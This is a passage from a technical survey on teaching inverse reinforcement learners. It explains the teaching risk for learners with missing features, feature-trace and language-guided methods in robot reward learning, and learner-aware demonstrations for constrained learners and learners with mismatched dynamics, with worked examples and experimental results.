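The learner's actual performance improves much faster than the risk falls. The optimal policy reaches cell 5 as quickly as possible and returns to it every second step, and any other policy collects fewer discounted visits there. Once the learner recognises cell 5, only the optimal policy lets it match the demonstration exactly. Its loss is then 0, although the bound in Theorem 1 is still 6.4. The later lessons would matter if the learner reused its reward elsewhere. For example, if someone closed off cell 5, a learner that recognised only cells 3 and 5 would have no reason to prefer cell 4 to cell 2.

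Choosing greedily does not always give the best set of features. Suppose the reward depends equally on two features and not at all on a third, and the learner starts with none of them. The teacher has one sensor for each relevant feature and one that reports the sum of all three. TRGREEDY picks the sum first, because it lowers the risk to 0.58, while either single-feature sensor would lower it only to 0.71. Adding a second sensor lowers the risk to 0.5, but choosing the two single-feature sensors would have lowered it to 0.

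The set of teachable features must exclude $\mathbf{w}^*$. Adding $\mathbf{w}^*$ as a row reduces the risk to 0 in one step whatever the learner knew before, but Haug and colleagues point out that this amounts to telling the learner the true reward function. A teacher who could do that would hardly need to choose features. They justify the restriction by the cost and availability of sensors and, for human learners, by the need for features to be simple combinations of things a person can observe.

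However, a feature can be nearly the same as the reward. In the corridor, "how far right of the middle you are" is a natural feature, and it is proportional to $\mathbf{w}^*$. A learner that is taught this feature still needs a demonstration to learn that right is better than left.

### TRGREEDY against random choice and simulation

Haug and colleagues first checked which features TRGREEDY picks on a 10-by-10 grid divided into 25 blocks. A few blocks had high rewards, a few were obstacles with large penalties, and the rest had rewards close to 0. In 100 runs, each starting from a random worldview matrix with five rows, TRGREEDY usually taught the feature of a high-reward block or an obstacle first. This is expected from the formula for the new risk, since those blocks have the largest weights.

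They then compared three teachers on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, the same kind of grid they had used to test the risk. Each of the 100 runs used a new grid and a new random set of 70 teachable features. The discount factor was 0.9. The first teacher used TRGREEDY. The second, RANDOM, taught a randomly chosen feature in each round. The third, PERFGREEDY, simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and taught the one that produced the best policy.

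TRGREEDY did significantly better than RANDOM in all their experiments, and PERFGREEDY did slightly better than TRGREEDY. TRGREEDY and RANDOM had taught equally many features after each round, so the difference between them came from which features they chose. This helps to answer whether the risk is more informative to a teacher than the number of missing features, which the experiment with random worldviews left open.

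PERFGREEDY's small advantage requires a lot of computation. It simulates 70 training runs to choose the first feature and 69 to choose the second, so ordering all 70 features takes nearly 2,500 runs. Each run repeatedly solves for an optimal policy. Haug and colleagues describe the resulting run time as very high. TRGREEDY needs only a short matrix calculation for each candidate feature.

PERFGREEDY also requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm, while TRGREEDY needs only $\mathbf{w}^*$ and the kernel of $A^L$ to compute the risk. But because the risk ignores the dynamics, TRGREEDY may teach a heavily weighted feature that no sensible policy would encounter.

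### Finding out that a feature is missing

People who teach robots rarely know the kernel of the robot's worldview matrix, and they may not realise that anything is missing. Research in robotics has therefore looked for ways for the robot to notice the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from a common model of human behaviour, in which people choose better trajectories more often:

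$$P(\xi \mid \mathbf{w}, \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\langle \mathbf{w}, \Phi(\xi)\rangle\big).$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory $\xi$, and the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1. $\beta$ describes how closely the person follows the reward, from 0 for random behaviour to infinity for perfect optimisation. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If only low values of $\beta$ are plausible whatever the weights, no reward the robot can represent explains the behaviour well.

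They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with the highest available $\beta$. A person's less precise demonstration of the same preference led to the same weights with a lower $\beta$. Another demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body. The robot had no feature for this, and its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

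This method uses the problem in Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1, that good behaviour can look suboptimal to a learner with missing features. The learner in the corridor would get a clear warning, because the optimal policy looks suboptimal under any weight other than 0 for the middle cell.

The method can also miss a dangerous gap. In the six-cell grid, a small cost per cell fully explains the path from the bottom row to the exit, so the path doesn't reveal the gap to a learner that cannot tell grey from white. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it can represent many different rewards. Such a robot needs many varied demonstrations to find that no single reward fits them all.

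### Supplying the missing feature

Once a robot has detected a gap, it could ask for more demonstrations of the whole task. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed asking for *feature traces* instead. To teach a robot about distance from a laptop, a person places its arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so the robot can assume that the earlier of any two states has the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the paper's experiments, gives 741 such pairs.

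The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons to compute the feature from its raw inputs, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects. It then adds the network's output to its list of features with a weight of 0, and adjusts that weight using the human correction it could not explain before.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations of the task. Both had access to the features the robot already knew. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward than the network's at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. In a simulator, 12 users with technical backgrounds then taught three features with 10 traces each. Rewards built on their features still outperformed those the network learned from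 an expert's demonstrations.

The users taught features that the researchers had described to them, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to struggle with abstract features such as comfort. Correlated inputs also caused problems, so the researchers had to train each feature on either positions alone or orientations alone.

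*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to robots that learn every feature from traces before they learn the combined reward. But teaching features with traces is not always the best use of a teacher's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that, in tests with a simulated human and a real robot, its combination of these three kinds of input did better than the feature-trace method whenever a feature was missing, even though that method received 10 traces for each missing feature.

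People can also name a feature in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then add distance from the laptop to the robot's features, broaden this to distance from any electronic device, and remove irrelevant features. The language model writes the new features as code, and the robot learns their weights from demonstrations.

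The researchers tested the method, called FLEX, in seven small navigation scenarios that required different combinations of edits. On a scale from 0 (the worst trajectory) to 1 (the best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1. A method that could only add features scored 1 when the task required only adding, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature and 0.69 when it needed all three edits.

TRGREEDY never removes a feature, because removing one cannot lower the teaching risk. But the teaching risk doesn't account for the difficulty of learning weights from limited data. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, and irrelevant features can receive weights by coincidence. In longer sequences of corrections on a simulated robot arm, the methods compared with FLEX got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses the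 same problem by using instructions to identify which parts of the state matter and training the reward to ignore the rest.

FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which its developers say works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also learns nothing about weights from the correction, so it would not learn from "stay even further away from the laptop" that distance from the laptop should get more weight.

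### Asking about features that the demonstrations neglected

A robot can have a feature and still learn nothing useful about it. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from the laptop vary. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was not paying attention to it. Its teaching risk may still be 0, because it has the features it needs and lacks only informative demonstrations.

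In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People who care about a feature and attend to it tend to keep it within a narrow range. The robot compares the observed spread with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either optimised or ignored the feature, and infers which set of features the person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

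When the robot learns the reward, it relies on the first batch of demonstrations mainly for the features that the person seemed to attend to, and on the second batch mainly for the features it asked about. In simulation, each learner received 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more. Learners that asked about the features the method had identified generally recovered more of the true reward than learners that asked about random features.

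Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. They measured how much the new demonstrations changed the robot's performance, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories:

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
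| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The improvement is small and depends on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot treated both batches alike, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what the person was attending to, and the robot can reasonably assume it knows this only if it has asked.

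The robot always named the correct feature, so this study did not test the detection method. People interpreted the request differently. Some showed the robot a safe working distance from the laptop, while others moved as far from the laptop as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and they had no clear preference among the three conditions.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near 0. It then picks the comparisons that should teach it the most. After five questions in simulation, this beat a standard method by 13.0% on average across 20 settings, and by 30.8% in the best case. In another 12-person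 study, this starting belief and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than either alone. Here too, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. If the list is wrong, the robot may discard something it had learned correctly.

People rated the physical demand of answering these questions at 3.8, while participants in the earlier study rated guiding the arm at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

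### Adapting the teacher to the learner's representation

A teacher can also choose examples that suit the learner's existing representation instead of trying to change it. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studied this with class labels, not rewards. The teacher and student saw the same items arranged differently on a grid. The teacher revealed the label of one item from each class, and the student had to label the rest. An example in the middle of its class on the teacher's grid may be among items from another class on the student's.

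In experiments with 480 people, students generally did better the more closely the two grids agreed. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one that mislabelled 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8. This resembles the corridor, where a worse policy could be a safer demonstration. But a wrong label and a suboptimal policy are different kinds of error, so the numbers do not apply to reward learning. The simulated students also simply copied the label of the nearest example and never changed their representations.

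### Learners that build their own representations

The teaching risk assumes that the learner's features are a linear map of the teacher's and that the teacher knows the kernel of that map. Neither assumption seems realistic for a neural network that learns its own representation. Haug and colleagues left nonlinear settings to future work.

The reward must be linear in the features, but this is less restrictive than it sounds because each feature can be any function of the state, including a neural network or a piece of code. With a finite number of states, the teacher can also give every state its own feature, as in the corridor. Any feature that the learner computes is then a linear function of the teacher's features, because it assigns one number to each state.

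The teacher can also use this to estimate the risk without computing the kernel. It records the network's features in a large random sample of states and fits the true reward to them by linear regression without a constant term. The estimate is the square root of the fraction of the reward's sum of squares that the fit leaves unexplained. The teacher still needs to know the true reward in those states, and must repeat the calculation whenever training changes the network's features.

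Teaching a feature may help even a network that learns its reward directly from raw inputs. If the network can represent almost any reward, its teaching risk is close to 0 and new features cannot lower it much. In the experiments with feature traces, however, the network that learned from demonstrations received all the inputs needed to compute distance from the laptop and still learned worse rewards. Bobu and colleagues attribute such failures to the large number of reward functions that fit the same demonstrations. Teaching a feature reduces that number, and the teaching risk does not measure this benefit.

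## Demonstrating to a learner that has its own constraints

A vegetarian won't copy a robot's demonstration of roast chicken, even if the robot teaches them new features. The robot can only change what it demonstrates, and its best choice may be a dish it would otherwise rank well below roast chicken.

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe such a learner with two sets of features. The reward depends on the usual features $\phi(s)$. The learner's own preferences depend on *preference features* $\phi_c(s)$, such as whether a dish contains meat, whose expectations under a policy $\pi$ are written $\mu_c(\pi)$.

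### Soft and hard constraints

The learner with *soft* constraints extends maximum causal entropy IRL. It solves

$$\max_{\pi,\;u\geq 0,\;v\geq 0}\; H(\pi) - C_r\sum_i u_i - C_c\sum_j v_j$$

subject to

$$|\mu(\pi)_i-\hat\mu(\Xi)_i|\leq u_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \mu_c(\pi)_j\leq b_j+v_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy, $u_i$ is the amount by which the learner misses the demonstrated total of reward feature $i$, and $v_j$ is the amount by which it exceeds its own limit $b_j$ on preference feature $j$. $C_r$ is the penalty for each unit of mismatch, and $C_c$ is the penalty for each unit of violation. A learner with a high $C_c$ keeps to its limits even if it then matches the demonstrations poorly. The general model also allows other norms, other convex constraints and a margin within which mismatch has no penalty.

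A learner with *hard* constraints is a limiting case, in which the penalty weights $C_r$ and $C_c$ are both so high that entropy no longer matters, and $C_c$ is far higher than $C_r$. This learner never exceeds its limits and gets as close to the demonstration as they allow. Let the feasible set $\Omega^L$ contain the feature expectations of every policy that respects the limits. If the demonstrated feature expectations lie in $\Omega^L$, the learner matches them exactly. Otherwise it *projects* them onto $\Omega^L$ by picking a policy whose feature expectations are the nearest point in the set.

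### A star and a plus

The nearest policy can be very bad. Suppose an agent can collect stars, worth 1 each, and pluses, worth 0.9 each. Let $x$ be the share of its time spent on stars and $y$ the share spent on pluses, so $x, y \geq 0$ and $x + y \leq 1$. The optimal policy collects only stars. But the learner dislikes something next to the stars, so it accepts only $x \leq 0.1$.

| Demonstration $(x, y)$ | Reward of the demonstration | What the learner does | Reward of the learner |
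|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.55 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | (0, 1) | 0.9 |

After watching the optimal policy, the learner collects as many stars as its constraints allow and then does nothing useful for the remaining 90% of its time. Its constraints also allow pluses, but the demonstration contained none, so collecting any would take the learner further from the demonstration. Each 0.1 of its time that the teacher moves from stars to pluses makes the demonstration worse by 0.01 and the learner better by 0.09, until the stars in the demonstration fall to the learner's limit.

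This outcome depends on how the learner measures distance, which is Euclidean in the table. A learner that looked only at its largest mismatch would already miss the demonstrated stars by 0.9, so it could add pluses up to a share of 0.9 without getting further from (1, 0). Its reward would then depend on how it breaks ties.

Theorem 1 of Tschiatschek and colleagues defines the value of learner-aware teaching as the difference between the best reward the learner could earn within its limits and the reward it earns after watching $\pi^*$:

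$$\max_{\mu\in\Omega^L}\langle \mathbf{w}^*,\mu\rangle - \big\langle \mathbf{w}^*, \operatorname{Proj}_{\Omega^L}(\mu(\pi^*))\big\rangle \geq 0.$$

In the example, this is $0.91 - 0.1 = 0.81$. The theorem assumes the teacher can convey exact feature expectations, without sampling error. The inequality follows immediately, because the projection is a point in $\Omega^L$ and cannot be better than the best point there. One reviewer told Tschiatschek and colleagues that a teacher who ignores the constraints should obviously do worse, which made the results sound trivial.

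The difference can be zero even when the constraint stops the learner from copying the teacher. Suppose the learner is willing to collect stars but will work only half the time, so $x + y \leq 0.5$. It projects (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), which is also the best it can do under this constraint. The constraint reduces how much the learner collects but does not change what it should collect, so the teacher can safely ignore it.

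### AWARE-CMDP

When a learner has hard constraints, the teacher can find the best policy that satisfies them and demonstrate it. The learner will match this policy exactly, and no other demonstration could lead to a higher reward. Tschiatschek and colleagues call this teacher AWARE-CMDP, after the constrained Markov decision process it solves.

When the limits are linear, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Its unknowns are the numbers $z(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The teacher maximises

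$$\sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,\langle \mathbf{w}^*,\phi(s)\rangle$$

over all $z \geq 0$ that satisfy

$$\sum_a z(s',a) = (1-\gamma)P_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,z(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,\phi_c(s)_j \leq b_j \quad\text{for every } j.$$

The equations ensure that some policy can produce these shares. They require the time spent in a state to equal the time that starts there, given by the starting distribution $P_0$, plus the time that flows in from other states. The inequalities express the learner's limits, on the same scale as $z$. The teacher then gets its policy by dividing $z(s,a)$ by the total of $z$ for state $s$. A 10-by-10 grid with five actions has 500 unknowns, which is small for a linear program.

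Under a limit such as "at most 10% of the time on stars", the resulting policy may have to choose randomly between actions, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

### AWARE-BIL

Soft constraints make the teacher's problem harder, because the learner trades its limits off against matching and against entropy. The teacher now faces a *bi-level* problem, with one optimisation inside another:

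$$\max_{\pi^T} R(\pi^L) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^L \text{ solves the learner's problem for demonstrations of } \pi^T.$$

To avoid solving the learner's problem afresh for every possible demonstration, Tschiatschek and colleagues replace it with its optimality conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at any solution. These conditions imply that the learner always ends up with a softmax policy for a reward that is linear in both sets of features. They also determine the weights:

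- The weight of a reward feature lies between $-C_r$ and $C_r$. It equals $C_r$ if the learner collects less of the feature than the teacher showed, and $-C_r$ if it collects more.
- The weight of a preference feature lies between $-C_c$ and 0. It equals $-C_c$ if the learner exceeds its limit, and 0 if it stays strictly below it.

The teacher can therefore search these ranges for the weights whose softmax policy earns the most true reward, then demonstrate that policy. The learner can match it exactly with the same weights, so it ends up with the policy the teacher chose. Tschiatschek and colleagues call this teacher AWARE-BIL.

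AWARE-BIL starts its search from some set of weights and improves them step by step, using a variant of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. In each step, it changes each parameter slightly to measure how the learner's true reward and preference totals respond. It then solves a small linear program to find the most promising direction within the allowed ranges and moves to the best point along that direction. Every slight change requires computing a new softmax policy, and there are two parameters for each reward feature and one for each preference feature.

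The problem is not convex, so the search can end at a local optimum rather than the best solution, depending on where it starts. Tschiatschek and colleagues ran it from two starting points and kept the better result. One sets every parameter to zero, and the other uses the reward weights that the learner would infer from the optimal policy.

### Five learners in an object world

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested AWARE-BIL on 10-by-10 grids with two stars worth 1, two pluses worth 0.9 and two dots worth 0.2. An object reappears as soon as the agent collects it, so the best plan is to walk to a star and stay there. Each time the agent collects an object, the episode ends with probability 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that started on a star and never left would earn 9.17 on average.

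The grids also contained coloured cells called distractors. One green distractor shared a cell with a star and another was one cell away from a star. Two yellow distractors were one and two cells away from pluses. Five learners differed in which distractors they wanted to avoid, and each new learner in the list kept all the dislikes of the one before. With $C_r = 5$, $C_c = 10$ and limits of 0, they earned the following average rewards over 10 random grids:

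| Learner | What it newly avoids | Learner-agnostic teacher | AWARE-BIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| L2 | Green in the same cell or one cell away | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| L3 | Green two cells away, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| L4 | Yellow one cell away | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| L5 | Yellow two cells away | 0.00 | 1.30 |

With the learner-agnostic teacher, L2 collected almost nothing, even though its preferences did not count against pluses or dots. L2 collects fewer stars than the teacher showed, so it gives stars the highest weight available, 5. But a star that triggers one preference feature also incurs a penalty of 10, for a net value of −5. If the teacher collected only stars, any plus or dot that L2 picks up is more than the teacher showed, so these objects also get a weight of −5. L2 then has reason to avoid every object in the grid.

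A reviewer asked Tschiatschek and colleagues why AWARE-BIL does worse as the constraints increase, and whether it might fail for learners with many of them. Much of the decline comes from the constraints themselves, which reduce what a learner can earn under any teacher. L2 has to give up the stars, and a learner that collects pluses as efficiently as L1 collects stars would earn $0.9 \times 8.00 = 7.20$, which is what L2 earned. L5 avoids the surroundings of both stars and pluses. It would earn 1.60 if it collected dots equally efficiently, and it earned 1.30. It is harder to say how much L3 and L4 could have earned, and their results varied more between grids.

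Tschiatschek and colleagues also compared AWARE-CMDP with the learner-agnostic teacher for learners with hard constraints. These learners accepted a discounted total of up to 2.5 for each preference feature, so they could still collect some stars. On 10-by-10 grids, L2 earned 7.62 with AWARE-CMDP and 3.94 with the learner-agnostic teacher. According to the appendix, L3 earned 7.68 and 3.11, and L1 earned 8.42 with either teacher. The gap stayed about as large on 20-by-20 grids. L2 and L3 lost roughly half their reward when the teacher ignored their constraints, while the learners with soft limits of 0 lost nearly all of it.

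All these experiments used small grids with known linear rewards, whereas the paper's motivating examples are cooking robots and surgical simulators. One reviewer gave this as a reason for not rating the paper higher.

### How much the penalty weights matter

The appendix repeats the soft-constraint experiment with other values of $C_r$ and $C_c$. The results for L2 and L3 show when a teacher can afford to ignore the constraints:

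| $C_r$ | $C_c$ | L2, agnostic | L2, AWARE-BIL | L3, agnostic | L3, AWARE-BIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 4.49 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 7.20 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.17 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 6.90 | 0.01 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.14 | 8.13 | 0.01 | 5.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.46 | 8.44 |

L2 does well with the learner-agnostic teacher only when $C_r$ is larger than $C_c$, because otherwise a star with one active preference feature loses its positive weight. Penalties add up across features, so with $C_r = 10$ and $C_c = 5$, two active features would cancel out a star's positive weight, which may be why L3 still failed at these values. When the penalty for violations was small, at $C_c = 1$, all five learners overrode their preferences and copied the teacher.

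Doubling $C_r$ from 5 to 10 at $C_c = 5$ raised L2's reward with the learner-agnostic teacher from 0.17 to 8.14. A teacher that knows what the learner dislikes, but not how strongly, may therefore be unable to tell whether the optimal demonstration would succeed or fail. AWARE-BIL was safer because it never did worse than the learner-agnostic teacher by more than 0.03, but it needs to know the learner's features, limits and penalty weights. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) studies a teacher that has no access to the learner's model and must rely on the learner's behaviour.

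The table also suggests that AWARE-BIL's search sometimes gets stuck. At $C_c = 10$, raising $C_r$ from 5 to 10 only widens the range of weights the teacher can choose from, so the best achievable reward cannot fall. Yet L2's reward fell from 7.20 to 6.90, and its standard error rose from 0.01 to 0.17. Unless the two sets of random grids differed in difficulty, the search must have ended at a poor solution in some of them.

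Even L1, which has no preferences, benefited slightly from AWARE-BIL when $C_r$ was 1, earning 5.93 instead of 5.67. With weights of at most 1, L1 acts so randomly that it often misses the stars. From a demonstration that collects only stars, L1 would also learn a weight of −1 for pluses, so it would avoid the next best objects. AWARE-BIL can choose a demonstration from which L1 learns a positive weight for pluses.

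### When the demonstration teaches the wrong reward

The strategy has a drawback if the learner's constraint later disappears. A teacher that demonstrates (0.1, 0.9) shows mostly pluses, although stars are worth more. A learner that keeps matching this demonstration earns 0.91 when it could earn 1, whereas one that had watched the optimal policy would start to collect only stars.

A learner that infers a reward from the same demonstration may also wrongly conclude that stars and pluses are worth the same. If it assumes that the teacher was free to do anything, only equal rewards explain why an optimal agent would spend time on both objects. The learner has mistaken the constraint for a lower reward, so it has no reason to prefer stars once the constraint is gone.

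The learner can avoid this mistake by accounting for its own limit. If it assumes that the teacher chose the best policy with $x \leq 0.1$, the demonstration makes sense only if stars are worth at least as much as pluses. Otherwise the teacher would have collected pluses all the time. The demonstration therefore misleads only a learner that does not realise the teacher adapted to its limit.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses what such a learner can infer if the teacher earns an entropy bonus. In a small example, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. It would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint limits that action to 75%. A learner that ignores the constraint infers a reward difference of 1.1, which would lead an unconstrained agent to choose the better action 75% of the time. A learner that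 knows about the constraint concludes only that the difference is at least 1.1. This is correct but less precise, because any difference of 1.1 or more produces the same behaviour under the constraint.

The paper also tests what happens when someone lifts the constraint. In a grid of 36 cells, two cells carried a reward, and the agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The learners received the exact behaviour of an agent that was optimal under these limits, as an AWARE-CMDP teacher would be apart from the entropy bonus. Some learners could assign a reward to every cell, others only to the 20 cells at the border. The table shows how much they lost, counting true reward plus the entropy bonus:

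| Cells that can have a reward | Learner accounts for the limits | Loss with the limits | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 36 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| 20 | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 36 | No | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where the learner ignored the limits but could assign any reward to each cell. It could imitate the agent almost perfectly by distorting the reward to make up for the limits. When the limits were removed, the distortion remained and this learner did worst of all. Its good behaviour under the limits was therefore very weak evidence that its reward was correct.

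Accounting for the limits was enough for near-perfect results in this grid, but the paper proves that it does not guarantee them in general. A learned reward is guaranteed to work under every possible limit and after small changes to the dynamics only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. The learner with 20 possible reward cells recovered such a reward because no reward in its class could match a combination of potential shaping and the costs of entering the restricted areas.

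AWARE-BIL can distort the reward even though its learner keeps separate weights for rewards and preferences. For L5, the best remaining objects are dots, worth 0.2. A higher weight makes a softmax learner head for dots more reliably, so AWARE-BIL can gain reward by pushing their weight towards the limit of 5. L5 rarely gets near a star, so the weight of stars hardly affects the reward that AWARE-BIL maximises. If L5 lost its dislike of distractors, the method would not ensure that it preferred stars to dots.

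### When good behaviour now is enough

Tschiatschek and colleagues define the teacher's goal as a high true reward $R(\pi^L)$ for the policy the learner adopts, and do not claim to teach the correct reward. By this standard, 0.91 is clearly better than 0.1.

The adapted demonstration is often better even if the constraint will later disappear. Suppose the teacher can demonstrate only once and the constraint applies for a fraction $f$ of the time the learner acts. A feature-matching learner that watched (0.1, 0.9) earns 0.91 throughout. A learner that watched (1, 0) earns 0.1 while the constraint applies and 1 afterwards, or $1 - 0.9f$ on average, ignoring discounting. Showing only stars is therefore better only when the constraint applies for less than a tenth of the time. This threshold is low because pluses are worth nearly as much as stars. If pluses were worth 0.2, the adapted demonstration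 would earn 0.28 throughout, and showing only stars would be better for any $f$ below 0.8.

A vegetarian's constraint is likely to last, so a teacher loses little by adapting to it. Tschiatschek and colleagues also mention a novice surgeon who does not yet have the confidence to imitate a difficult procedure. This constraint should disappear with practice, and a surgeon who had learned to value only the easier procedure would then be worse off. The teacher can avoid this by demonstrating again when the novice is ready, if the teacher is still present and notices the change.

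Relying on good behaviour is also risky if someone else will learn from the learner. An observer who sees the learner collect pluses cannot tell whether it considers stars worthless or off limits. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), a paper on inferring constraints from behaviour, notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same trajectories.

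Later research has mostly studied constraints from this observer's side, where the limits belong to the demonstrator and the learner has to discover or adopt them. In *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner has to stay within a cost limit that it can infer only from the expert's trajectories. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from several experts with different goals to separate their shared constraints from their individual preferences. An observer could apply the same idea to stars and pluses. If learners with very different tastes all avoid the stars, a shared constraint is a more plausible explanation than a shared dislike.

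## Demonstrating to a learner with different dynamics or a mistaken world model

The learners in the previous section could do what the teacher did but chose not to. Other learners are willing to copy the teacher, but the same behaviour leads to different results for them, or they believe it does. In the example of the dry and icy roads, a learner who will drive on ice needs to see earlier braking. A learner who wrongly believes the dry road is icy may conclude from late braking that the teacher doesn't mind sliding into a junction.

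When the learner's dynamics really differ from the teacher's, their best policies may differ too, so the teacher should demonstrate what is best under the learner's dynamics. When only the learner's beliefs are wrong, the best policy is the same for both. The teacher should then correct the learner's world model before demonstrating, because otherwise the learner will use its mistaken model to interpret the demonstrations.

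### What a difference in dynamics costs

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum causal entropy learner that sees how much of its discounted time the teacher spends in each state. The teacher does what is best under its own dynamics $T^E$ and never adapts to the learner, so their results are about learners rather than teaching. The learner knows its own dynamics $T^L$ but not the teacher's. The reward depends only on the state. They measure the mismatch by the action whose outcomes differ most:

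$$d(T^L,T^E) = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^E(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical dynamics to 2 if some action never leads to the same state in both worlds. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that the learner would adopt after watching a teacher with the learner's own dynamics, and $\pi_2$ the policy it adopts after watching the actual teacher. If the learner can match the state visits it sees, then

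$$|R(\pi_1)-R(\pi_2)| \leq \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L,T^E),$$

where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward of any state and both policies act in the learner's world.

The proof relies on the fact that a learner that matches a teacher's state visits earns the same reward as the teacher. So $\pi_1$ earns the best possible reward in the learner's world, and $\pi_2$ earns the best possible reward in the teacher's world. The loss is the difference between these two optimal values, and a known theorem bounds that difference by the distance between the dynamics. A teacher who knows the reward and both sets of dynamics can therefore calculate the loss directly instead of bounding it.

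Viano and colleagues illustrate the bound with a three-state example. The agent starts in a state worth 0 and chooses once between two actions. The first leads to a good state worth 1 per step, the second to a bad state worth −1 per step, and the agent then stays there forever. In the learner's world both actions always work. In the teacher's world the first action leads to the bad state with some probability, say 10%. The distance is then 0.2, because the first action's probability of reaching the good state falls by 0.1 and its probability of reaching the bad state rises by 0.1.

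With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the good state earns 9. The teacher always takes the first action but accidentally reaches the bad state one time in ten. The learner copies these accidents as if they were choices, taking the second action 10% of the time. It therefore earns $0.9\times 9 - 0.1\times 9 = 7.2$, which is 1.8 less than if it always reached the good state.

The learner's inferred reward is better than its behaviour. A softmax policy chooses the first action 90% of the time when the reward is 0.24 higher in the good state than in the bad one. The true difference is 2, but the inferred reward still ranks the states correctly, so a learner that simply maximised it would always take the first action and lose nothing. Maximising the inferred reward no longer helps if the teacher slips more than half the time, because the learner would then infer that the bad state is better,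 even though the teacher would still prefer the first action.

### How tight the bound is

The general bound for this example is 18, ten times the actual loss. The loss here is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, so the bound is too high by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The example therefore shows only that the loss can grow in proportion to the distance, although Viano and colleagues call the bound tight because of it.

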